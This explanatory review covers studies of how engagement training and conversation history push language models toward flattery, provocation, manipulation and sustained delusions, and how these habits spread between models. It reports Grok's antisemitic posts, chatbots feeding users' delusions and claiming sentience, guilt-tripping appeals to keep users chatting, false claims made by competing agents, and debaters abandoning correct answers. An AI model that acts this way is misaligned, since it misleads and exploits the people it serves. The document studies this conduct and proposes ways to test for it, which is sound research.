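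The models made these choices from the first round, before any results could have shown them which memes did well. They seem to have started with the assumption that offensive memes would be popular. In most cases the simulation gave harmful memes the highest basic score, but it also removed some of them, and six of the ten models had a lower return under pressure. A model's assumptions about what attracts attention can therefore lead it to behave badly even when this doesn't increase its return.

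Language models can also make false claims under competition without being trained to. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) simulated trade between competing agents and found that 12.6% of 2,583 emails were misaligned, mostly because they contained false factual claims. The simulation was not designed to elicit deception. Provocative or false output from a product is therefore weak evidence that its developer trained it for engagement.

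The best-known public case involved a chatbot's instructions. On 8 July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. In an apology a few days later, xAI blamed an update to the system around the chatbot, which was active for 16 hours, and said the underlying language model was not the cause. After testing parts of the instructions, xAI singled out lines that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its reply engaging. According to the company, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its usual values and to reinforce hateful views already in the thread.

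xAI's explanation supports the idea that asking a model to be engaging can make it provocative, but the other two lines also encouraged provocation, and the company did not publish its tests. Because the instructions were in a prompt, xAI could read the offending lines and delete them within a day. A developer who trains a model on engagement signals has no such lines to delete, and the resulting behaviour stays in the model's weights until further training changes it.

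Grok's ordinary replies were much milder. For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and early October 2025. An automatic detector flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic. Most of these were obscene or insulting, and none were classed as threats or attacks on someone's identity. Three annotators read the flagged replies and found that Grok was usually playing a character at a user's request or copying the hostile tone of the conversation.

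The 0.09% figure is weak evidence about the July incident. Grok's antisemitic posts were attacks on people's identity, but the detector found no such attacks, so either the sample or the detector missed them. The researchers could not collect posts that had disappeared from X, and in July they sampled only about 150 conversations every six hours, half the usual rate. At that rate, sixteen hours would have supplied about 400 conversations even if nobody had deleted anything. The detector also used a high threshold, and it measures toxic language rather than falsehood or political bias.

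### How much of the evidence concerns outrage

There is very little direct evidence that engagement training produces outrage. No one appears to have trained a current model on real people's engagement and published a measurement of how outrageous it became. The nearest result using real users' signals is the BlenderBot experiment by Pang and colleagues, in which replies chosen to keep the user writing were more often controversial, but that experiment did not retrain the chatbot. The nearest result from training is by El and Zou, who found a rise in populist rhetoric, but it was only one to three percentage points with their main audience and came from simulated voters.

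There is stronger evidence that training for engagement leads to flattery and exaggeration than that it leads to outrage. Meta's characters became more cheerful as the company trained them to be engaging, and OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o flattered people. Insults are unlikely to earn a model hearts or thumbs-up clicks in a private chat, so the risk of outrage is probably greatest for a model that writes public posts and is rewarded for replies. This is an inference from how people respond to one another.

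People may respond differently to a machine. Within the same conversations, Grok's posts received about 8% fewer likes and 37% fewer replies than people's posts did. Migliarini and colleagues suspect that Grok's neutral tone and lack of a social identity put people off. Their published comparison is between Grok and people, so it doesn't show whether Grok's rude replies got more likes or replies than its polite ones. If the neutral tone is the reason, training Grok to get more replies could make it less neutral.

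## How conversations change from turn to turn

Most of the experiments described so far measure single replies. In a conversation, each reply affects what the user writes next, and both messages become part of the text that the model reads before it answers again. Suppose the model tells the restaurant investor that his plan is smart, and he replies, more confident than before, that he may invest twice as much. The text now includes both his enthusiasm and the model's earlier praise, and each makes further praise more likely. A chatbot can therefore become more flattering over an hour of conversation even though its weights don't change.

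To measure the effect of training, researchers need to give the same conversation to two models that differ only in their training, and to measure the effect of context, they need to give one model two different conversations. The two effects can also strengthen each other. Suppose a model endorses bad plans 30% of the time at the start of a chat and 35% of the time after an hour of friendly talk, and that preference training raises these rates to 35% and 60%. Researchers who tested only opening messages would find that training adds 5 points and miss that it adds 25 points after an hour. If they tested only the trained model, they would attribute its whole 25-point rise to context, although the untrained model rises by only 5 points. None of the studies below reports all four rates.

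### The same model with different histories

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 queries each. They asked five models about ten everyday disputes, adapted from Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no history, with a student's real conversations, or with a memory profile generated from those conversations. Changes in the table are in percentage points.

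| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with real conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no clear change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Gemini sided with the user in under a third of cases without a memory profile and in about three-quarters with one. Jain and colleagues changed only the input, so training can't explain the difference. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and they suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. They could have settled this by testing the instruction with a blank profile or a stranger's, but they didn't.

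Some of the effect has nothing to do with the user. When Jain and colleagues gave the models long histories assembled at random from unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks, sycophancy still rose by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Most of Gemini's 12-point rise with real conversations may therefore come from the length of the history. Llama's results are the least reliable, because it produced gibberish with 38% of the students' histories and the researchers had to exclude those.

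Political slant depended more on what the history revealed. The students rated how closely explanations of policy issues matched their own views. With both models tested, a history brought the explanations closer to a student's views only if the model could work out those views.

A user's mood can have a similar effect to a long history. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, asked seven models to evaluate the narrator of a Reddit post about a dispute, then sent each model only the post, as if the user had written it. The models dropped their criticism in 28% to 46% of the cases where they had originally criticised the narrator. This gap reflects the change in prompt as well as sycophancy, because only the first prompt asked for an evaluation.

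Li and colleagues kept the user's post the same and added a line to the model's instructions about how the user had been feeling lately. Mentioning loneliness raised the rate at which models dropped criticism by a further 12.9 points on average, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Since even joy had an effect, vulnerability can't be the whole explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose the most, by 17 to 25 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate changed little when the mood appeared in its instructions, but rose by 16 points when users said they were distressed.

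When the post was an unpopular opinion, the models usually became evasive instead of agreeing. Among the opinions GPT-4o had disagreed with, the share on which it took no position rose by 63 percentage points when the user was angry. That is a large shift, but it is based on only about 38 posts. A lonely person may also need sympathy first, and a good friend might save criticism for the next message. The experiment ended after one reply, so it can't show whether the models were delaying their criticism or withholding it altogether.

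### How users and models affect each other

*PRISM-X*, published in May 2026, studied whole conversations. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries chatted with four Llama-based chatbots side by side, without knowing which was which. A language model then graded each user and chatbot message from 1 to 10 for sycophancy and for relationship-seeking, which means a chatbot acting like a friend instead of a tool, or a user acting like a friend instead of someone using a tool. A user's message counted as sycophantic if it praised the chatbot excessively or agreed with it without good reason.

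The researchers analysed these grades with cross-lagged regression, which predicts each speaker's behaviour from what both speakers did one turn earlier. In simplified form,

M(t) = a · M(t−1) + b · U(t−1) + other terms

U(t) = c · U(t−1) + d · M(t−1) + other terms

where M(t) and U(t) are the model's and the user's sycophancy at turn t. The coefficients a and c capture each speaker's tendency to carry on as before. The other terms allow for some people and some conversations being more effusive throughout. That leaves b, which measures whether an unusually sycophantic user tends to come before a more sycophantic model, and d, which measures the reverse.

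The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's profile.

| Path from one turn to the next | Human users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, user to model (b) | 0.151 | −0.084 |
| Sycophancy, model to user (d) | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Relationship-seeking, user to model | 0.139 | −0.084 |
| Relationship-seeking, model to user | 0.074 | −0.016 (not significant) |

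With human users, sycophancy in one speaker tended to precede more of it in the other, but in a short chat with an ordinary user this feedback adds very little to the sycophancy a model starts with. If a model's reply is one point more sycophantic, the user's next message is 0.057 points higher, and the model's response to that is higher by 0.151 × 0.057, or about 0.009 points. Most of these users never flattered the chatbot, and 90% of the human scores were the lowest possible.

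The regression also can't prove that one speaker influenced the other. If the user mentions a new baby, both speakers may become warmer for several turns because the subject has changed. The coefficients combine all four chatbots, two of which the researchers had trained further on people's preferences, so they don't show whether that training strengthened the loop.

### What this means for training on simulated users

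Simulated users behaved differently from the start. Their sycophancy averaged 3.41, compared with 1.18 for people. When they became more flattering, the chatbot became less flattering on the next turn. Their relationship-seeking depended heavily on their own previous message (coefficient 0.581) and hardly at all on the chatbot's behaviour.

Methods that train on the outcome of a whole conversation, such as the search that Wang and colleagues used to raise charity donations, have to learn how a reply at turn two changes the user at turn five. If a simulated user is equally friendly whatever the chatbot does, these methods can't learn that a friendly chatbot makes people friendlier. A developer who tests the trained chatbot on simulated users could also see it become less friendly during a long chat and conclude that it is safe, even though the chatbot and a real person would tend to make each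 other friendlier.

Simulated users are more useful for judging which replies people like. In *PRISM-X* they favoured long, specific and sycophantic answers about as strongly as people did, and they ranked the four chatbots in the same overall order. Training on simulated users could therefore teach a model to flatter much as training on real users would, while misrepresenting how conversations develop after the flattery. The simulated users were poor at predicting individuals' preferences, picking a participant's favourite chatbot 32% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The simulator was a fairly old model with a simple prompt, and a better one might match real users more closely.

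### Romance, sentience and long conversations

The feedback may be much stronger among people who become deeply involved with a chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, from March 2026, covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm from using chatbots. All the logs contained signs of delusional thinking. Some users believed they had made a scientific breakthrough, and others believed the chatbot was conscious. One user died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

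A language model labelled the messages for 28 features, and the researchers then fitted a separate regression for each feature:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ · F + β₂ · (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

F is 1 if the message has the feature and 0 if not. In this regression, romantic messages and claims of sentience tended to come before much longer stretches of conversation.

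The regression doesn't show that romantic messages lengthened the conversations. A message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages after it, and one halfway through a 40-message conversation has 20. So comparing messages at the same relative position amounts to comparing the total lengths of their conversations. The coefficient would be just as large if romantic messages had no effect and were more common in conversations that were going to be long anyway. A better test would compare conversations that had reached the same number of messages, one with a romantic message at that point and one without, preferably from the same user.

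After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. The baseline is the average over all 19 users, some of whom spent months in romantic role-play while others discussed physics, so part of the increase comes from differences between users.

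The logs are not enough to establish that engagement training caused the romantic messages. Most of the conversations whose model the researchers could identify were with GPT-4o, and OpenAI had trained at least one version of it partly on thumbs-up clicks. But the logs include no similar model trained without user feedback for comparison. Users also asked for love scenes and gave the chatbot characters to play, and a model trained on a lot of fiction can continue a love story without being rewarded for it. According to the study, companies often say that they don't optimise for time spent, but researchers can't check this claim from the logs.

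### Which speaker keeps a delusion going

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly the same logs turn by turn. It models the log-odds that a message endorses a delusion as a baseline plus the accumulated influence of earlier messages. That influence jumps whenever a speaker endorses a delusion, then decays with each turn. Its initial strength and half-life (the number of turns it takes for half the influence to fade) can differ for each of four paths.

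| Path | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average influence over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot, but less than a quarter of that effect remained one turn later. The chatbot's own delusional messages influenced its later messages for much longer. About three-quarters of this influence remained after one turn, so it built up with each new delusional message, and on average it contributed more than any other path of influence. A chatbot may therefore sustain a delusion mainly by staying consistent with what it has already said, even when the user has stopped pushing the delusion.

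If so, a company needs to test both whether its model avoids bad replies and whether it can recover from one. Mehta and colleagues point out that existing tests mostly check how a model answers a delusional user. Such a test could miss a chatbot that answers well at first but keeps repeating a mistake once it has made one.

The order of the messages is good evidence that these chatbots did more than echo their users, because a version of the statistical model with no path from chatbot to user fitted the data much worse. But a long discussion of a secret theory of physics would produce runs of delusional messages from both speakers even if neither influenced the other, and the analysis has no measure of topic. The labels may also exaggerate how long influence lasts. The language model that assigned them was given the three previous messages each time, so one misleading passage could affect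 several labels in a row. The 19 users were selected because something had gone badly wrong, so the figures don't apply to ordinary chats.

### Ways to keep a user from leaving

A reward for continued conversation should affect replies most when the user is about to stop. In the middle of a lively chat, perhaps 95% of replies get an answer whatever they contain, so adding something to keep the user talking can raise that rate by at most five percentage points. After the user says good night, a plain farewell might get an answer 5% of the time, and training would strongly favour a reply that gets one 25% of the time.

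The mildest way to prolong a chat is to close with a question, such as an offer to list what the investor should ask his friend. This can be what the user needs. A teaser holds back something useful so that the user has to ask for it. An emotional appeal makes the user feel guilty for leaving, with a line such as "Leaving already? I thought we were having such a nice time." *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a 2025 study by De Freitas, Oguz-Uguralp and Kaan-Uguralp, *Emotional manipulation by AI companions*, which found that companion apps use emotional manipulation when users try to end a conversation.

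These appeals may come from written instructions instead of training, and training on user signals can also have the opposite effect. Meta's assistant asked about half as many follow-up questions after it was trained on heart reactions. In *PRISM-X*, users liked a chatbot trained on people's pooled preferences better than the original, but they didn't send it more messages or write more text. A second chatbot, which also adapted to each person's past ratings, did get more. But participants were talking to four chatbots at once and had to continue for at least two minutes, so the study is a poor test of whether people would stay up late to keep chatting.

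Users may not object to the subtler methods. For *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), Shi, Xiao and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in eleven situations. Participants readily noticed when a chatbot claimed false authority or pried into their private lives. They often missed flattery and long-windedness, or accepted them as normal chatbot behaviour. A smaller group recognised manipulation but liked it because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants were reacting to prepared examples, so the study doesn't show how much longer they would have kept chatting. It suggests, however, that a company can't rely on complaints or low ratings to reveal that its chatbot prolongs conversations.

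The motive for a closing question may also be commercial. Shi and colleagues cite reports that a conversational search service tested sponsored follow-up questions as advertisements. A user who accepts one continues the chat and sees the advertiser's message, and this would count as a success under an engagement signal.

### How training changes the response to resistance

*PRISM-X* measured an effect of training as well as the feedback between speakers. Each participant sent the same opening message to all four chatbots. Over the conversations that followed, the two chatbots that the researchers had trained on preference ratings scored higher than the other two for sycophancy (by 0.50 points), relationship-seeking (0.63) and specificity (0.46). Both specificity and sycophancy went with higher ratings from participants. Specificity had the strongest link, with each extra point going with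 a rating 4.9 points higher out of 100, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy.

In a July 2026 experiment, *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang examined what training does at a difficult moment in counselling, when a client argues against changing. They studied motivational interviewing, a method for helping people change habits such as heavy drinking. At such moments, the counsellor should accept the client's feelings and still keep the possibility of change open. The counsellor can fail by giving in and dropping the subject, or by confronting the client with warnings and orders.

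The researchers trained three small open models with DPO on points in real counselling transcripts where the client resisted. The preferred replies were good ones, while the rejected replies gave in to the client in one version and confronted the client in another. A language model then compared each trained model's replies with the original model's on 142 new cases. It judged which reply better kept the client's goal in view (persistence) and which showed more respect for the client's position (attunement). The table gives results for Qwen3-8B with 95% confidence intervals, where 50% means no change.

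| Version compared with the original | Preferred for persistence | Preferred for attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, no training | 45% (37–53) | 81% (74–87) |
| Fine-tuned on good replies | 35% (28–43) | 52% (44–60) |
| Trained against giving in | 52% (44–60) | 53% (45–62) |
| Trained against confrontation | 40% (35–45) | 61% (56–65) |

Training against confrontation made the model more respectful but less persistent. In one example, a client says he has only five or six beers over an evening. The original model replies that this can still be binge drinking and asks how he feels about it. The trained model calls his remark a good point and says that the way he drinks matters more than the total. Persistence also fell in the other two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and in all nine training runs. Attunement improved in Llama but not in Qwen2.5.

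Because the clients' words were identical, the change must come from the training. Reducing the penalty for moving away from the original model made the change larger. With β at 0.05 instead of 0.5, the trained model won 26% of comparisons on persistence and 73% on attunement. Training against giving in had no clear effect, probably because these models already rarely gave in.

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of persistence to preference optimisation, because instructions alone raised attunement without clearly reducing persistence. Their table only partly supports this. The interval for instructions alone overlaps with the one for training against confrontation, so instructions may have reduced persistence by a similar amount. Fine-tuning on good replies, with no rejected replies, also reduced persistence at least as much as training against confrontation did, so the good examples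 or fine-tuning itself may be partly responsible. Persistence is also hard to judge. Three people with counselling training often disagreed about it, although their majority view matched the language model's choice in 76% of cases with a clear winner.

The preferences in this experiment came from a scoring guide, not from users. But users who dislike being challenged could create similar data by giving a thumbs-down to an unwelcome warning. In early tests, Chen and colleagues found that scripted examples of bad counselling hardly changed what the model wrote, because it already avoided such replies. Only examples of its own failures made a difference. Users of a live product always rate the model's own replies, so their ratings are the kind of data that can change its behaviour.

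The experiment covered one reply per client. In a longer conversation, the model's remark about the beers would be part of the input for every later reply. If chatbots tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies, as they seem to in the delusion logs, one concession could make the next more likely, and the harm from training could grow over the conversation. To test this, researchers would have to run the original and the trained model through many turns with the same kind of client and check which model still mentioned the drinking.

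## Whether the trained habits persist when models talk to each other

No one appears to have taken two matched copies of a model, trained only one on engagement signals, and compared how they talk to other models. The claim that habits learned from people carry over to such conversations is therefore an inference. The relevant evidence comes from small groups of models in which two chat freely, several debate a question, or one judges the others' answers.

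The trained habits probably persist to some extent when models talk to each other, because the same weights produce a model's replies whoever its partner is. Developers also divide a chat model's input into labelled slots for their own instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. When they connect two models, they can put each one's messages in the other's user slot. A model that receives "I'm putting my savings into my friend's restaurant" in that slot has little evidence of whether a person or a program wrote it.

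If both models have the habit, it could grow. Let F(t) be the amount of flattery in message t, and suppose that

F(t) = s + g · F(t−1)

where s is how much a model flatters unprompted and g is how strongly it returns flattery. Between two identical models, flattery settles at s/(1 − g) if g is between 0 and 1. With s at 1, it settles at 2 when g is 0.5 and at 5 when g is 0.8. Training that raised g from 0.5 to 0.8 would have no effect on opening messages, or on chats with a partner who never flatters, but it would more than double the flattery between two copies. Real values of g may be small or even negative, as they were when *PRISM-X* paired chatbots with simulated users.

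The habit could also fade. A message from another model may lack the signs of loneliness or distress that make chatbots hold back criticism, and a task with a checkable answer leaves less room for praise. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's behaviour in tests, reports that staff sometimes found the model "disrespectful" when it assigned work to subagents (models working under its direction), with commands that could come across as shouting. Anthropic suggests that curt orders may simply be more efficient. These are anecdotes, and giving orders is different from chatting, but they suggest that a chatbot's manner with people may not carry over to every exchange with another model.

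### The nearest comparison of trained and untrained models

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested whether models give up correct answers when other models disagree. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the assistants developers made by training those models further.

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 400 multiple-choice humanities questions that the model, on its own, answered correctly with a probability above 80%. The researchers added arguments that three other models had written in advance for a wrong answer, and measured how often Llama switched to that answer.

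| What the prompt contained | Share of answers that switched |
|---|---|
| A blunt claim from the user | 44% |
| Three unnamed arguments | 36% |
| Three unnamed arguments and a line saying that all three agree | 81% |
| Arguments from three named models and the same line | 76% |
| Deliberately weak arguments from three named models and the same line | 30% |
| The named models' strong arguments, placed among the model's own earlier replies | 98% |
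| The named models' strong arguments, placed in the output of a software tool | 98% |

Adding a line that announced agreement more than doubled the effect of the same arguments, while naming the models did not increase it. With four other models, three wrong and one right, moving their messages out of the user slot raised the switching rate by 47.5 percentage points. The effect was weakest in the user slot, where a simple habit of pleasing users should have made it strongest.

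Base models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families switched at least as often as the corresponding assistants in 10 of 12 comparisons. A model can therefore learn from ordinary text to follow a group, without anyone rewarding it for pleasing people. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that later training partly protects models against peer pressure.

That conclusion may not hold in a live debate. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's test, the model saw the other models' arguments before it answered, and the prompt ended with the words "The correct answer is (", which forced it to pick a letter. Yao and colleagues compared training stages and found that base models mostly kept their answer when a user objected, while assistants dropped it much more often. Debaters usually answer first and hear objections afterwards, so later training may do more harm in a debate than this test suggests. Neither study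 isolates engagement training, because the assistants had also learned from written examples and from other kinds of preferences.

### Debates with a right answer

In a typical debate, each model answers a question alone, reads the others' answers and then answers again. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) ran five-round debates with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and MMLU Pro, a harder test of academic subjects. They measured how often a disagreement "collapsed", meaning that at least one model began with the right answer but not all of them ended with it.

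| Debaters | CommonsenseQA: best model alone | After debate | Collapse rate | MMLU Pro: best model alone | After debate | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 85.5% | 83.6% | 82% | 66.5% | 66.6% | 63% |
| Two Llama | 85.0% | 83.7% | 86% | 62.9% | 62.0% | 62% |
| One of each | 85.5% | 81.0% | 80% | 66.5% | 65.8% | 55% |
| Three Qwen | 85.5% | 85.6% | 43% | 66.5% | 72.1% | 32% |
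| Two Qwen, one Llama | 85.5% | 85.9% | 43% | 66.5% | 73.0% | 27% |

A collapse rate of 86% includes debates in which one model was still right at the end and the other had not adopted its answer, so it doesn't mean that models abandoned 86% of their correct answers. Discussion mostly lowered accuracy with two debaters but raised it on the harder test with three, though some of that gain may come from having a third vote. Debate should also be compared with letting a model think again, and *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that models correcting their own answers in isolation did better than identical models in an unguided debate.

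Yao, Shang and colleagues attribute the collapses to sycophancy. They had GPT-5-mini score how far each debater echoed the others without reasoning independently, and this score correlated at 0.90 with how often debaters abandoned correct answers. But they had instructed GPT-5-mini to count changing an answer to match others without independent reasoning as sycophancy. The two measures therefore overlap, and a high correlation was likely whatever made the models change their answers.

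The researchers then used instructions to set each debater's agreeableness on a scale from 1, a "troublemaker", to 8, a "peacemaker". Two Qwen debaters scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on CommonsenseQA across 45 combinations, and did worst when both were peacemakers. A Qwen debater paired with a Llama debater scored between 79.0% and 82.1% across 81 combinations, and did best when both were troublemakers. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 points, on MMLU Pro.

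The paper recommends mixing agreeable and stubborn debaters, but the evidence against pairing two very agreeable debaters is clearer than the evidence for any particular mix. Some of the difference in accuracy between combinations is also chance, because the best of 81 would look good even if all were equally accurate. The effects of agreeableness may be small partly because it matters less when debaters start with the same answer.

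A debater that holds its position helps most when it is right and the others are wrong. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's tests, adding one model that argued for the correct answer reduced switching by 54 to 73 points. Prompting debaters to be accurate seems to help less. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) asked whether sycophancy learned from users might extend to other models, and tried a prompt that offered a reward for correct answers. The debaters still changed from right to wrong answers about as often as without it.

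Yao, Shang and colleagues also tested a judge that read the debate and chose one of the answers. With two debaters on CommonsenseQA, the judge chose wrongly in 36–41% of the disagreements in which one side started with the right answer. This is much lower than the collapse rate without a judge, but a judge must pick an answer, so the debate can't end in deadlock. A random choice between a right and a wrong answer would be wrong 50% of the time, so the judge was only modestly better than chance on these questions.

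Making the judge more or less agreeable hardly changed accuracy, perhaps because there is no obvious way to please two debaters who disagree. A model reviewing a single report can please its author by approving it, so the result may not apply to reviewers. All these differences in agreeableness also came from instructions, and a trained habit could be harder to switch off.

### Two models with nothing to do

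Conversations without a task often end strangely, but the models' training to please is not always the cause, as Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) show in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*. They connected Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B, gave them an opening sentence from a source such as a novel or a news article, and let each respond 25 times. In 35 of 50 conversations, the models fell into a loop. One that began with train stations at night turned into a list of places the writer likes to go: the local grocery store, the local pharmacy, the local post office and so on.

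Both were base models without preference training, so training to please users can't explain the repetition. Language models tend to continue a pattern in the text before them, and here each continuation became the other model's input. The set-up also encouraged loops, because each model received only the other's latest output and the researchers capped outputs at 50 tokens (word fragments), which often cut sentences short. They note that longer outputs might change the pattern.

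For the May 2025 system card of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic connected two instances of the model and gave them open-ended instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the instances soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence, and then thanked each other profusely. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or nearly empty messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

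Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to drift into from many starting points, and says it emerged without intentional training. Even in automated safety tests that gave the model a specific task or role, the state appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of cases.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains the drift as a small bias that grows each time one copy responds to the other. It compares this to image generators that repeatedly redraw a picture until it becomes a caricature. In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish discuss a similar feedback loop. This mechanism, the same as in the formula for flattery, is plausible, but neither piece tests it. It also doesn't explain where the initial bias came from. Preference training could have made Claude warm and appreciative, but its training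 data probably also included writing about spirituality and about artificial minds.

Being unable to leave also seems to have affected what the instances wrote. When Anthropic let them end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually stopped before the spiritual stage. Much of the later material may be what a chat model writes when it still has to reply after a conversation has finished.

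Conversations between two copies of Claude end differently from one version to the next. For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. The blissful ending appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Claude Opus 4.6 ended by exchanging single emojis in 57% of its conversations, while 55% of Mythos Preview's became a coherent but circular discussion of being unable to finish. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emojis per conversation and Opus 4.5 used 0.2. Changes to a model can alter how it behaves with a copy of itself, but successive versions differ in too many ways to tell which change was responsible.

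Models from other companies can reach a similar state. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, had models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted into spiritual talk, but Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not. The result for Sonnet 4.5 conflicts with Anthropic's, so the instructions or the definition of bliss must matter. In the same study, models answered dangerous requests more safely after these dialogues, and most safely after the blissful ones. Odd conversations between models therefore do not always mean that their behaviour has worsened in other respects.

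### When one model's style affects another's

Conversations between copies can't show which of two different models has more influence. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, first against copies of themselves and then against each other. The researchers converted each final message into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar messages had similar numbers, and calculated how far a model had moved towards its partner:

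pull on A = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

Here a and b are where models A and B end up when each talks to itself, and m is where A ends up when it talks to B. The pull is 0 if A moved no closer to B's usual ending and 1 if it moved all the way there. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest average pull, 0.67, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, 0.27. These figures probably overstate the partner's influence. Because a appears in both brackets, random variation in where A's debates with itself end raises the pull above zero even if B has no effect.

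Ko and Geiping also had a language model score each message for traits such as flattery, defined as praise of the partner or the conversation. They compared each model's scores when talking to other models with its scores when talking to a copy of itself. Models' flattery rose most when their partner was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5. Models that flattered more when talking to their own copies also tended to draw more flattery from others. Claude Haiku instead led its partners to comment on the conversation itself.

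This is the best evidence that flattery can pass from one model to another. It doesn't show that engagement training causes the flattery, because the models come from different companies and differ in size, data and every stage of training.

### How to test for transfer

A direct test would start with two copies of the same model. Researchers would train one on engagement signals and the other on a reward for accuracy, using the same prompts and the same amount of training. Without the accuracy-trained copy, any difference might come from extra training in general. They would then run every pairing on the same tasks and score each model's messages separately. The figures below are invented and show flattering phrases per thousand words.

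| Model being scored | With an accuracy-trained partner | With an engagement-trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-trained | 10 | 13 |
| Engagement-trained | 18 | 30 |

With the same accuracy-trained partner, the engagement-trained model uses 8 more flattering phrases than the accuracy-trained model, so the habit has persisted. If the difference in chats with people were 16, half of it would have faded. The accuracy-trained model goes from 10 flattering phrases to 13 when its partner is engagement-trained instead, so some flattery has spread to it. The same change of partner adds 12 phrases for the engagement-trained model, 9 more than the 3 it adds for the accuracy-trained model, which shows that the habit grows when both models share it.

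The tasks should include free conversation, debates on questions with known answers, and reviews of work that contains planted mistakes. Each model should record its answer privately before any discussion, because two copies of one model will often agree from the start. Researchers should also count changes both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. If a model gives up 8 correct answers in 100 questions but adopts 12 correct ones from its partner, discussion has raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points, and reporting only the 8 would make useful listening look like sycophancy. Researchers should measure the length of messages as well as their tone, since a longer message has more room for praise.

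Researchers could replay a recorded conversation to both models and compare their next replies, which would separate the trained habit from the feedback that builds up in a live exchange. They could also tell the models in some conversations that their partner is an AI, to test whether the habit depends on the partner seeming human. The experiment would need several independent training runs, because even a thousand conversations with one trained model can't show whether another run would have produced the same habits.

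Some suitable models already exist. El and Zou, and Williams and colleagues, trained small models on simulated reactions and have the original versions for comparison. The three copies of its assistant that Meta trained with different weights on heart reactions would be better, if they still exist. Having those copies talk to each other would show whether models that learned to say goodbye to people also say it to other models.

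## Agent networks where posts compete for likes and replies

On a social network for AI agents, engagement can change what the agents write without anyone retraining them. Agents vote on posts, the site shows popular posts to more agents, and those agents' models read the posts before writing their own. Language models tend to imitate the style of the text they read, so a style that wins votes can spread.

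This takes both ranking and copying. Let x be the share of posts with an outraged opening, and suppose the site is w times as likely to show one of these posts as a calm one. The outraged share of what agents see is then

f = w · x / (w · x + 1 − x)

and the outraged share of what they write next is

(1 − c) · b + c · f

where b is how often the model would open with outrage if it had read no other posts, and c is how strongly agents copy what they see. With b at 5%, w at 3 and c at 0.5, the share climbs from 5% to about 31% and stays there. If the site gives outraged posts no advantage, or the agents don't copy, it stays at 5%.

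In this process b never changes. If the site went back to showing posts in chronological order, the share of outraged posts would drift back to 5%. An agent that left the site would write as it did before joining, unless it had saved old posts in its memory. But training a new model on the site's posts would raise b, perhaps to around 31%, and the new model would open with outrage even when it had read nothing.

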